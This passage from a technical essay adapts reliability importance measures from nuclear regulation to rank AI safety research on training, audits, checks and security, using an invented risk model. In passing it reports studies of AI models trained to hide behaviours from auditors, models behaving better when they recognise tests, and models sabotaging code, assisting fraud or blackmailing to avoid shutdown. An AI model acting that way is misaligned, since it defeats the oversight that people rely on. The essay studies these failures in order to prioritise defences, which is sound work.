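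Removing a premise removes the whole risk only within the model. Carlsmith notes that such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to account for this. If removing the premise left all of that extra risk in place, RRW would fall from infinity to about 6 with one added point and to about 3.6 with two. An infinite RRW therefore often means that the analyst has modeled only one path to the outcome.

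### Thresholds, groups and the committee's advice

Nuclear regulators ran into most of these problems when they tried to use importance measures for real decisions. Around 2000, the NRC was considering which plant equipment needed special regulatory treatment, and it asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to evaluate the measures. The committee replied in February 2000 with the letter *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*.

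The letter describes one scheme then in use, which classed equipment as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1, if its RAW was above 100, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its RAW was above 2. Other applications used different thresholds, and some plant operators put more weight on RAW than on Fussell-Vesely importance. ACRS objected that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radiation. It also warned that gaps in a PRA, such as incomplete treatment of fires or human performance, would distort the importance measures.

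The scheme does not help in the AI example, because all four parameters have a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1 and therefore count as highly significant. Such thresholds are meant to pick out a minority of items in a large plant model. In a model of AI risk with only a handful of parameters, most will usually exceed the threshold.

The committee's other objection was that importance measures usually apply to individual items, while a decision may affect many items at once. A group can be significant even if none of its members is. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, had already found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group. They concluded that some common measures are therefore not realistic measures of sensitivity.

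The three checks are a group of this kind. If one check is certain to miss, the risk rises from 0.0057 to 0.0106, which gives that check a RAW of 1.86. If two are certain to miss, the ratio is 3.58, and with all three it is 7.02. Adding the three separate increases to the baseline gives only 3.58, and multiplying the three RAWs gives 6.43, so neither calculation recovers the group's value. An analyst who relied on a RAW threshold of 2 would dismiss each check separately and overlook that a flaw in their common method could multiply the risk by seven.

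RAW for single checks can make a shared method look unimportant, while adding up the fractional reductions for single checks overstates the benefit. The fractional reduction is 0.860 for one check and also 0.860 for all three together, because a single perfect check is enough to stop every action that doesn't skip the checks. Adding the three separate values would count the same 86% three times and give 258%.

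Software can also understate a group's importance. When components can fail from a common cause, analysts often split each failure into an independent part and a shared part. Bäckström and colleagues explain that their program, RiskSpectrum, then calculates the fractional reduction for the independent part alone. In an AI risk model built that way, the figure for "first check misses" would leave out misses shared by all the checks, which may be most of the first check's misses. A reviewer should ask for a separate run in which everything the research would affect changes together.

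ACRS preferred to avoid importance measures where possible. It wrote that risk-informed decisions are best made by calculating how each option would change the frequency of core damage or of a large release. It accepted importance measures for sorting equipment because the effect of special treatment on those frequencies was hard to calculate. Even then, it wanted the expert panel sorting the equipment to see sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods and an evaluation of the effect on risk.

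This advice suits the ranking of AI safeguard research even better than it suits power plants. A plant's risk model may have thousands of events, and rerunning it for every option once took a lot of computation. Recalculating a formula with four parameters takes seconds. The hard part is estimating how research would change the parameters, and using 0 or 1 in place of that estimate is no easier to justify.

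### What the extreme cases are good for

RAW is a sensible measure for the extreme case. *Importance Measures in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, a 2011 paper in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, recommends RAW and its generalisations when components have already failed or staff plan to take them out of service. For ranking, it favours criticality importance, another name for the fractional reduction.

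Suppose a bug disables all three checks and the developer has to decide whether to keep the AI model running during repairs. The probability of a miss is 1 while the checks are disabled, so no one has to guess the size of the change. The risk for a full year without checks would be 0.04, an increase of 0.0343. If the harmful attempt is equally likely on any day, thirty days without checks would add 0.0343 × 30/365 = 0.0028, raising the year's risk by about half. Zheng and colleagues list increases of this kind, in the frequency or probability of core damage, among the measures the NRC uses to decide how long equipment may stay out of service.

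Research rarely makes a safeguard fail completely, so RAW is a poor measure of the benefits of research, but it still helps identify safeguards worth protecting. A RAW of 7.02 for the checks is a good reason to monitor them closely, even if no known research could improve them.

RRW is more useful for research because it shows the most that improving a single parameter can reduce the risk, which is the reduction from setting that parameter to zero. Haugen and Rausand call the absolute reduction, R − R(0), the improvement potential. It is 0.0057 for harmful goals and for audits, 0.0049 for the checks, and 0.0007 for security failure.

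A low ceiling on risk reduction can rule out a research direction without forecasting how well the research will go. Lowering the audits' miss rate from 0.40 to 0.35 would reduce the risk by 0.05 × 0.01425 = 0.00071, slightly more than perfect security could. Anyone confident that audit research would achieve at least that much can rank it above security research, however well the security research might go. Security research would then need a different justification, such as a path to catastrophe that the tree leaves out.

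We can conclude much less from a high ceiling. Audits have the highest possible ceiling, but research that lowered their miss rate by one percentage point would remove 2.5% of the risk. The ceilings also overlap, because several improvements can prevent the same catastrophe. As fractions of the baseline risk, the four add up to 2.98. Each is an upper limit for one research direction alone, so they can't be used as shares for dividing a research budget.

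## Setting a credible size of change for each research direction

Setting a parameter to zero gives the most that research could achieve, which is usually far more than it will achieve. To rank research directions, the analyst needs the value the parameter would have if the research succeeded.

### Credible improvement potential

Reliability textbooks already have a measure for this. Improvement potential, R − R(0), assumes a perfect fix, but Rausand points out that in practice nobody can make a component perfectly reliable. He therefore defines credible improvement potential, which uses an achievable value instead of a perfect one, such as the state of the art for that type of component. If q is the event's present probability and q′ the achievable one, then

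Credible improvement potential = R(q) − R(q′)

For a single event, this equals B·(q − q′), where B is the Birnbaum importance. A shared parameter such as m again needs the full formula.

Credible improvement potential can distinguish between research directions that tie on improvement potential, such as harmful goals and audits. Their credible improvement potentials differ whenever research could lower one parameter by a larger proportion than the other.

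Choosing q′ is the hard part. *Credible Improvement Potential index for Reliability Importance assessment* (Catelani, Ciani and Venzi, 2016) studies a system with ten components and divides each component's failure rate by 4, a number based on a US military handbook that adjusts failure rates for equipment quality. One component failed 13 times as often as another but had backups. Over 24,000 hours, upgrading it improved the system's reliability by about 2%, compared with 5% for upgrading the more reliable component. Over 48,000 hours, each upgrade improved it by about 7%. The ranking therefore depends on the period as well as the size of the change.

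Catelani and colleagues also allow a different factor for each component, as long as the analyst sets them all by the same method. AI safeguards need different factors because a single one would rank a and u equally. For example, dividing either by 4 removes exactly three quarters of the risk. The analyst should still use the same method for every research direction, with the same deadline, a comparable budget and the same standard of evidence.

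### Absolute, proportional and odds scales

Suppose research lowers the audits' miss rate from 0.40 to 0.10. The miss rate falls by 0.30, or by a factor of 4. The odds of a miss, which are the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a catch, fall by a factor of 6, from 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 to 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.

If the analyst knows both values, the scale makes no difference to the calculated risk. The scale matters when a study measured the improvement from one starting value and the developer's safeguard has a different one. The table applies the same improvement to three starting values.

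| Starting miss rate | Same absolute fall (0.30) | Same factor (4) | Same odds factor (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | impossible (−0.10) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The absolute scale can give impossible values. On the proportional scale, the answer depends on whether the analyst counts misses or catches. In the original study, the catch rate rose from 0.60 to 0.90, a factor of 1.5. If audits start with a miss rate of 0.80, their catch rate is 0.20, and the same factor raises it to 0.30. That leaves a miss rate of 0.70 instead of the 0.20 in the table. The odds scale gives the same answer either way and always keeps the miss rate between 0 and 1.

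For small probabilities, the choice between the proportional and odds scales hardly matters. For example, halving s from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the odds by a factor of 2.02. For large probabilities, the proportional scale is right if the new method works like an extra filter that stops a fixed share of whatever got past the old one. Without a reason to believe that, the odds scale is a safer default, and it is worth checking whether the proportional scale would change the ranking. A claim of "a four-fold reduction" with no starting value is not enough for either calculation.

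### What published studies have measured

Studies of AI safeguards from 2025 and 2026 report improvements ranging from less than twofold to almost thirtyfold. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

The largest change comes from a defence against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that screen users' prompts and an AI model's answers. The test prompts were a random sample from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the safeguards. A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of these prompts, and adding both filters reduced this to 0.5%, a 28-fold fall. An answer counted as harmful if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

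Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured a later version by how often testers found a serious weakness, defined as an attack that obtained harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous generation of filters and one in about 198,000 against the new system, a 3.7-fold fall in the rate. That figure depends heavily on the single finding against the new system. If both systems were equally vulnerable per query, the new one would have at most one of the fourteen findings about 15% of the time. Two intermediate designs had rates between the old and new ones, which makes a real improvement more plausible, but a cautious low estimate would still be close to no improvement.

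Both results concern people seeking help with weapons. In the example, m is the chance that a check misses a harmful action by the AI model itself, so these results are only indirect evidence about m.

The evidence on audits is more direct. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 AI models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, not to confess to the behaviour. An AI investigator then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. The miss rate fell from 64.5% to 42.0%, a factor of only 1.5.

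This result shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In the example, the baseline is u = 0.40. If misses change by the same factor as in this result, u falls to 0.26, and if the odds do, it falls to 0.21. If catches do, it falls to 0.02, which would make audits look nearly perfect.

The average also combines very different results from different models. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, the best tool cut misses from about 60% to 13%, a factor of 4.5. The benefit largely disappeared for models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. The investigator also knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses, advantages a real audit may not have.

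For a, the relevant studies test ways to make training safer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%, and further training weakened this effect but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested an extra stage of training meant to limit the damage from later training on risky advice. In one version, the misalignment rate fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions like the training data and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other questions. Both rates fell by a factor of a little over two, so in this case the benefit carried over almost completely to the other questions.

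*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered the widest range of failures. The researchers had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the model trained with the best-scoring method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

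Chen and colleagues measure a method mainly by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score it closes, which an analyst has to convert into a failure rate. If the score is one minus a failure rate, closing 90% of the gap divides failures by 10, and closing 29%, as one run did for sycophancy, divides them by only 1.4. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' top score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The unseen benchmark is a better source for q′, since the agents did not optimise for it.

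### The coverage discount

A measured failure rate describes the cases in the test, while the model's parameter describes everything that could happen in the period. Suppose a safeguard reduces failures thirty-fold on tested cases, about as much as the 2025 filters did. If cases like these make up 60% of real failures and the safeguard does nothing about the rest, then

new value / old value = 0.4 + 0.6/30 = 0.42

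The parameter falls by a factor of only 2.4. In general, if the tests cover a share c of real failures and the covered failures fall by a factor of f, the parameter falls to (1 − c) + c/f times its old value.

Once f is large, the ratio depends almost entirely on the coverage c. Eliminating the covered failures would lower the ratio only from 0.42 to 0.40. Raising coverage from 60% to 80%, with f still at 30, would lower it to 0.23, an overall reduction by a factor of 4.4. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on estimating coverage.

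The share c is a share of baseline failures rather than of situations, so a test set could represent 95% of what an AI model does all day and still miss most of the failures, if these happen mainly in unusual situations. One way to estimate c is to collect failures found by other means after the test set was final, and count how many resemble something in it. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside their bounty programme found attacks on one of the intermediate designs that worked across the test questions, although no tester in the programme had found one as strong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure beyond those reported a year earlier, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Testing a safeguard only on the earlier scenarios, such as blackmail to avoid being shut down, would not have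 measured its effect on these failures.

Assuming that research does nothing for uncovered cases can be too pessimistic. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained AI models on documents describing seven rules, then on examples that demonstrated only five of them. The models followed those five almost perfectly. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so violations fell by factors of 1.7 and 1.2. If uncovered failures in the calculation above fell by a factor of 1.2, the ratio would be about 0.36 instead of 0.42.

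In other cases the assumption is about right. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail in that test but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, improved alignment on tests that were very different from the training material.

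Uncovered cases can also get worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on well-behaved examples increased misalignment in related situations, for all four models and all three pairs of topics tested. In one small model, privacy misalignment was 31.2% after training on good privacy examples and 13% after training on physical safety instead. If uncovered failures rose by half, the ratio above would be 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.62, erasing most of the thirty-fold improvement.

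### Test-aware behaviour and transfer

Even on covered cases, an AI model may behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. Suppose that before some new training it fails 10% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test. After the training it never fails when it recognises a test and fails 4% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is then 0.2 × 4% = 0.8%, an apparent 12.5-fold improvement. In use, if nothing looks like a test, the rate is 4% and the improvement is 2.5-fold. (These numbers are invented.)

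A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so excluding the runs in which it mentions the test may not fully correct the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also asks models directly to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. It adds that recognition matters less when the task itself prompts it and real users set the same tasks, because the model would then be equally suspicious in deployment. Clues in the test environment are a more serious problem because they are absent in real use.

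A model doesn't have to be deceptive for this to happen. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates accidental dependence on features of a test from strategic dependence, and argues that behaviour within the test can't reveal which kind is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found what looks like the accidental kind. They trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When told to format its answers like the code in its training data, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, with insecure code making up a fifth of the mixture. An analyst who used the standard result as the parameter would underestimate it by a factor of more than 50 wherever such prompts are common.

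An improvement may also not carry over to the developer's own model, which will differ from the one studied and will often be trained further afterwards. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a charter that put fairness ahead of profit. The model then followed the charter 90% of the time when fairness and profit conflicted. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples in the next stage of training with ones that favoured profit, the figure was 13%. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about it would not have revealed the change. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do next.

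The simplest order is to correct f for test awareness and transfer, then apply the coverage discount. With the 2.5-fold improvement above and 60% coverage, the ratio is 0.4 + 0.6/2.5 = 0.64, so the parameter falls by a factor of 1.6. The analyst has to avoid discounting twice, because if the uncovered 40% includes cases that the model would not recognise as a test, the coverage discount already makes part of the correction for test awareness.

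### Asking experts for a low, central and high value

These discounts require judgement, and a single number from an expert doesn't show how uncertain that judgement is. It is better to ask the expert for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value.

The question has to be specific enough that someone could later check the answer. Instead of "How much would better audits help?", the analyst could ask experts, "Suppose this project meets its stated aims within three years. Out of 100 AI models with harmful goals, how many would the audits then miss?" Assuming success keeps the size of the effect separate from the chance of success, which enters the ranking later. If experts also adjusted their answers because the project might fail, the analyst would count that risk twice.

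Every expert should see the same baseline and the same studies, including sample sizes and what the tests left out. The analyst then asks for the low and high values before the central one, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. It also helps to ask how each extreme could happen, such as how the audits could still miss 30 models out of 100 even if the project meets its aims.

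An expert's direct answer can be checked by asking separately about coverage and about the improvement on covered cases. Suppose the expert gives 40%, 60% and 80% for coverage, and 10-fold, 30-fold and 100-fold for the improvement. Together, the two pessimistic values multiply the parameter by 0.64, the central values by 0.42 and the optimistic values by 0.21. If the expert's direct answer was a ten-fold fall in the parameter, the two answers are inconsistent and the expert should reconsider one of them. The range from 0.21 to 0.64 is probably too wide. If each quantity has a 1 in 20 chance of being worse than its pessimistic value and the two are independent, the chance that both are worse is 1 in 400.

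Experts should answer privately before discussing their reasons, and then have a chance to revise their answers. The analyst should keep the individual answers as well as any average, because further testing could resolve a disagreement about coverage. People who work on a research direction may be optimistic about it, so each expert should estimate the size of change for every direction.

### The four changes in the example

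The example uses the following values if each line of research succeeds. Like the baseline, they are invented.

| Research direction | Parameter | Baseline | If research succeeds | Absolute fall | Factor | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer training | a | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Better audits | u | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4 | 6 |
| Better checking method | m | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
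| Better security | s | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.02 |

The coverage formula shows which assumptions these changes depend on. The change in a corresponds to a five-fold improvement, as large as the one Tice and colleagues measured, in only a quarter of real cases (0.75 + 0.25/5 = 0.80). The change in m corresponds to a three-fold improvement in 60% of cases, and applies to all three checks. One way to halve s would be to eliminate half of the security failures and leave the rest unchanged.

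The change in u is the most ambitious of the four, so a reviewer with time to question only one value should choose it. A four-fold fall is close to the best result Sheshadri and colleagues obtained on the easier-to-audit models, and far above their average. If research does nothing for uncovered cases, a fall this large also requires coverage of at least 75%, even if the new audits never miss a covered case.

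Better audits come first whether the change is measured by absolute fall, by factor, or by odds. The order of the other three is checks, training, security by absolute fall; security, checks, training by factor; and checks, security, training by odds. None of these orders ranks the directions by risk reduction, which also depends on where each parameter enters the formula.

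## Recalculating the risk and why rankings reverse

Once each research direction has a baseline value and a value for success, the analyst can calculate its effect directly from the risk model:

1. Set one parameter to its new value and leave the others at baseline.
2. Recalculate the risk and subtract it from the baseline risk.
3. Restore the parameter to its baseline value.
4. Repeat for the other directions, then sort them by the reduction in risk.

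Step 3 is easy to forget in a spreadsheet. If m stayed at 0.30 while the analyst tested better audits, the audits would appear to reduce the risk by 0.0014 instead of 0.0043, because the better checks would already have stopped most of the harmful actions.

The NRC used almost the same procedure in the 1980s to decide which of a long list of reactor safety issues to resolve first. Its staff had tried a points system in 1979 but found it too subjective. *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issue Prioritization Information Development* (Andrews, Gallucci and colleagues, 1983) set out a replacement. For each issue, the analyst found the affected terms in a typical plant's risk equation, assumed a fix, estimated how it would change those terms, and recalculated the risk. This took two to three staff-weeks per issue. Weakley and Widrig report the results for 31 issues, using information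 available in summer 1983. Andrews and colleagues intended the numbers only for allocating further study, and said that decisions about specific issues needed more detailed analysis.

### The ranking for the example

| Research direction | Change | New risk | Reduction | Share of baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better audits | u from 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.001425 | 0.004275 | 75% |
| Better checking method | m from 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.001858 | 0.003842 | 67.4% |
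| Safer training | a from 0.10 to 0.08 | 0.00456 | 0.00114 | 20% |
| Better security | s from 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.00535 | 0.00035 | 6.1% |

Each figure assumes that only one direction succeeds.

The next table compares this ranking with the rankings by the standard measures.

| Parameter | Recalculated risk | Birnbaum | Fractional reduction | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (audits miss) | 1 | 4 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
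| m (each check misses) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 (tied) |
| a (harmful goals) | 3 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| s (security failure) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 (tied) |

Audits rank last by Birnbaum importance but first when the risk is recalculated. Training ranks first, or ties for first, on all three standard measures but removes less than a third as much risk as either audits or checks do.

The rankings differ because the measures assume changes of different sizes, as Borgonovo and Smith note in *Importance measures with finite changes* (2012). Fractional reduction comes closest to the recalculated order here. Its only error is that it assumes training research would eliminate all harmful goals, when the research would eliminate only a fifth of them.

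*Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization* (2008) quotes a warning to plant operators in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 that risk rankings do not necessarily correspond to the changes in risk that follow when the ranked items change. The paper also notes that RAW is not defined for parameters in general, because a failure rate, for example, has no value that means "certain". The table can include a RAW for m only because m is itself a probability.

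### When one event overtakes another

Take two single events, i and j, and suppose i has the larger Birnbaum importance. Write Bi and Bj for their importances, and Δi and Δj for the amounts by which research would lower their probabilities. For single events the importance times the change is exact, so research on j removes more risk when

Bj·Δj > Bi·Δi

Dividing both sides by Bj·Δi gives the condition for a reversal:

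Δj / Δi > Bi / Bj

If the two changes are equal, the left side is 1 and the right side is more than 1, so the ranking by Birnbaum importance does not change.

Training has four times the Birnbaum importance of audits (0.057 against 0.01425), but the change in u is 15 times the change in a (0.30 against 0.02). Audits therefore overtake training, removing 15/4 = 3.75 times as much risk. Security cannot overtake training, because s would have to fall by more than 0.057/0.035 = 1.63 times the change in a, or about 0.033, and s starts at only 0.02.

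The condition becomes simpler when the top event requires both i and j. Each importance is then the total risk divided by the event's own probability q, so the condition reduces to

Δj / qj > Δi / qi

The intervention that lowers its event's probability by the larger percentage removes more risk. Audits remove more risk than training because they lower u by 75%, while training lowers a by 20%. The same rule applies to a chain like Carlsmith's six premises.

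A reversal can occur even when the importances differ enormously. In the water line that Laitonen and Niemelä studied, once a second valve and pump are added, the pipe has a Birnbaum importance of 1 and the original pump only 0.0011, so the pipe's importance is about 909 times the pump's. Suppose an engineer could make either one ten times more reliable. The pump's failure probability would fall by 0.009 and the pipe's by 0.000009. The pump's decrease is 1,000 times the pipe's, which more than offsets its lower importance. The system's failure probability therefore falls from 0.0000211 to 0.0000112 with the better pump, but only to 0.0000121 with the better pipe. A list of ranks would not show that the reduction from improving the pump is only 10% larger.

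### Unequal changes and curvature

Ranking by derivative can give the wrong order for two reasons. The first is that research changes some parameters much more than others, which the analyst can correct by multiplying each derivative by the size of the change. The second is curvature, meaning that the derivative changes as the parameter moves. Multiplying by the size of the change does not correct for this.

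| Parameter | Derivative | Change | Derivative × change | Recalculated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.01425 | 0.30 | 0.004275 | 0.004275 |
| m | 0.0294 | 0.20 | 0.00588 | 0.003842 |
| a | 0.057 | 0.02 | 0.00114 | 0.00114 |
| s | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |

The multiplication moves audits from last place to second, and its results for u, a and s are exact. It still ranks m above u because it overestimates the risk reduction from m, which sets the probabilities of three events and has a slope that falls as the checks improve. The estimated reduction for m, 0.00588, is larger than the whole baseline risk, so even perfect audits could not outrank the research on checks by this method.

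The reversal condition still works for a shared parameter if the average slope over the actual change replaces the derivative. For m, that average is 0.0192, so the ratio of slopes is 0.0192/0.01425 = 1.35. This is less than the ratio of changes, 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so audits overtake checks. With the derivative at baseline, the ratio of slopes would be 2.06 and audits would appear to stay behind. Calculating the average slope requires the recalculated risk, so this method explains the reversal but doesn't avoid the recalculation.

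Both causes also appear in a business example. Borgonovo, in *Sensitivity Analysis with Finite Changes*, studied a model of how many items a firm should order at a time. When five inputs changed, the best order size fell from 807 to 611 items. A measure based on derivatives ranked demand and the cost of capital first and second. But each had changed by only about 7%, and either change alone moved the order size by 27 items. The fixed cost of placing an order fell by 23%, which alone lowered the order size by 100 items, and the price per item rose by 30%, which alone lowered it by 95.

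Multiplying each slope by the actual change in its input corrects most of this ranking. Using slopes from the model's formula, the estimated fall is about 115 items for price and 94 for the cost of placing an order, so both move to the top. They are still in the wrong order because the formula is curved in both inputs, which makes the multiplication overstate the effect of the price rise and understate the effect of the lower ordering cost.

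### Break-even values

Audits rank first in the example because u is assumed to fall to 0.10, the most ambitious of the four changes. Calculating how far above 0.10 u could stay before checks ranked first would show how much the ranking depends on that assumption.

With the other parameters at baseline, the risk is 0.01425·u. Research on checks leaves a risk of 0.001858. Setting the two equal gives

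u = 0.001858 / 0.01425 = 0.130

Audit research beats research on checks only if it brings the miss rate below about 0.130. This is the break-even value. It assumes that m falls to 0.30, and a more or less successful project on checks would move it:

| Value of m if research on checks succeeds | Audits come first only if u falls below |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.232 |
| 0.30 | 0.130 |
| 0.20 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 0.056 |

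If u does fall to 0.10, checks would rank first only if m fell below about 0.252.

A list of ranks shows that audits come first but not how easily that could change. The break-even gives reviewers a specific question to check, which is whether the new audits would miss fewer than 13 out of 100 AI models with harmful goals. Some of the evidence suggests they would not. The average result from Sheshadri and colleagues would lower u only to 0.26 or 0.21, depending on the scale, so checks would come first. With the 4.5-fold reduction that the same researchers found on easier models, u would be about 0.09 and audits would come first. The ranking therefore depends on whether AI models with harmful goals would resemble those easier models, and studying that question is likely to be more useful than refining the other inputs.

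Some inputs don't affect a particular comparison. The probability that training produces harmful goals, a, multiplies the risk on both sides of the equation above, so it cancels. Two reviewers whose estimates of a differ by a factor of ten should still agree on the break-even between audits and checks, although they would disagree about how much either is worth.

Break-evens also show which parts of a ranking are robust. Audits remove more risk than the assumed training research if u falls below 0.32, so even the average result from Sheshadri and colleagues would be good enough. Security has no break-even against training, since even perfect security would remove only 0.0007, less than the 0.00114 that the training research removes. A reviewer can accept these two comparisons and concentrate on comparing audits with checks.

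Cillo (2017) identifies a similar gap in the standard measures, which do not show whether an event could change the decision. Here, the decision is which direction to fund, and a more accurate estimate of u is worth paying for only if the new estimate might fall on the other side of 0.130.

### Uses that remain for importance measures

Recalculation gives the answer directly, so importance measures are nearly pointless for a model with four parameters. They still help with larger models and with untested research.

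In a model with hundreds of events, rerunning a formula for each one takes little computation, but finding a credible new value for each one requires a review of the evidence and several experts' time. Importance measures need only the baseline model, so an analyst can use them to choose perhaps twenty events to review this way.

If the model is a slow simulation, rerunning it for each component can also take a long time. *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) estimates the measures from a single batch of runs. To estimate a component's RAW, for example, it takes the runs in which that component failed and divides the system's failure rate in those runs by its rate across all runs. In a test system with two pumps and two valves, 50,000 runs gave RAWs between 8.6 and 9.2, compared with an exact value of 8.84 for all four components. Setting each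 component to failed in turn would have required a separate batch for each.

Screening out the parameter with the lowest Birnbaum importance would have eliminated audits, the best direction in the example. Screening by fractional reduction is safer, because a low ceiling on an event's possible risk reduction is enough to rule it out. It is also safer to treat events that share a method as one item.

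Birnbaum importance can show how effective a new research direction would have to be to match an existing one, even when nobody can yet predict its results. Suppose someone proposes an untested way to prevent harmful goals. The importance of a is 0.057, so to match the 0.003842 risk reduction from research on checks, the new method would have to lower a by 0.003842/0.057 = 0.067, from 0.10 to about 0.033. Experts who could not predict the result may still be able to judge whether a two-thirds reduction is plausible.

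### Dividing by cost

A funder with a limited budget also needs to know what each reduction costs, because cost can reverse a ranking, as it does for two of the worked examples from Andrews and colleagues. They measured benefits in man-rem, a unit of total radiation dose across a population. Their best estimates were that better training and qualifications for plant staff would avert 150,000 man-rem of public exposure, and more reliable diesel generators 58,000. But the training would cost the industry and the NRC about $653 million, compared with $47 million for the generators. Training therefore averts about 230 man-rem per million dollars, and the generators about 1,240.

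In the AI example, audits remove only 1.11 times as much risk as checks do. If audit research costs over 11% more than research on checks, checks remove more risk per dollar. Most cost estimates are too imprecise to show which side of this break-even point the costs fall on.

Ranking only by this ratio favors cheap projects with small effects. Security research would reduce risk more per dollar than audits if it cost less than about a twelfth as much, but on its own it would leave 94% of the risk in place. Spending twelve times as much on it could not match the reduction from audits, because even perfect security removes only 12% of the risk. The analyst should therefore report the reduction and the cost alongside the ratio.

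The NRC gave cost less weight over time. According to *Appendix G*, the NRC's history of the program, the agency processed about 836 issues between 1983 and 1999. During that time, the staff simplified their treatment of costs because experience had confirmed that the size of the risk was the main factor in the rankings. The agency stopped using the ranking model after 1999 and instead treated every issue that passed an initial screening as highly significant.

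## The differential importance measure and its finite-change extensions

Recalculating the risk for one research direction at a time shows how much each would achieve if it alone succeeded. But a research programme usually aims to change several parameters at once, and the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects. *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* (Borgonovo and Apostolakis, 2001) introduced the differential importance measure (DIM) for proposals that affect several basic events. DIM covers only very small changes, but later researchers extended it to finite changes.

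### Definition

To calculate DIM, the analyst specifies a small change in every parameter and then finds each parameter's share of the resulting change in risk. If xi is a parameter and dxi is its small change, then

DIM of xi = (∂R/∂xi)·dxi / [sum over all parameters of (∂R/∂xj)·dxj]

The numerator is the parameter's first-order effect, its slope times its change, and the denominator is the sum of these effects over all parameters. Doubling every change doubles both, so only the relative sizes of the changes matter. Choosing those sizes amounts to choosing a direction in which all the parameters move together. *From differential to difference importance measures for Markov reliability models* (Do Van, Barros and Berenguer, 2010) uses the same idea to measure the importance of a system's states as well as its components.

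If every parameter changes by the same amount, that amount cancels out of the formula, and each parameter's DIM is its derivative divided by the sum of all the derivatives. DIM then ranks events in the same order as Birnbaum importance.

If every parameter changes by the same percentage, the percentage cancels, leaving the derivative times the parameter's value. This product ranks parameters in the same order as criticality importance, which is an event's Birnbaum importance times its probability, divided by the risk. For a single event, criticality importance equals the fractional reduction.

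Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018), in *Which parameters are important?*, suggest using these results to identify what a ranking assumes about parameter changes. Whether or not they say so, people who rank parameters by derivatives assume equal changes, and those who rank them by elasticities (the percentage change in risk for a 1% change in a parameter) assume equal percentage changes.

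The table gives DIM for the AI example under both assumptions and under a third, in which the changes are proportional to those expected from research.

| Parameter | Equal changes | Equal percentage changes | Research-sized changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (harmful goals) | 0.420 | 0.213 | 0.098 |
| u (audits miss) | 0.105 | 0.213 | 0.367 |
| m (each check misses) | 0.217 | 0.549 | 0.505 |
| s (security failure) | 0.258 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

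Each column adds up to 1, apart from rounding. Harmful goals rank first in the first column and third in the last, although both columns use the same risk model.

In the middle column, m ranks first by a wide margin, although eliminating misses by the checks would remove less risk than eliminating harmful goals or audit failures. It ranks first because it sets the probabilities of three events, so lowering it by 1% lowers the risk by about 2.6%, compared with 1% for a or u. The criticality formula therefore gives m an importance of 2.58, while its fractional reduction is only 0.860. A reviewer who sees "criticality importance" beside a shared parameter should ask which of these two measures it refers to.

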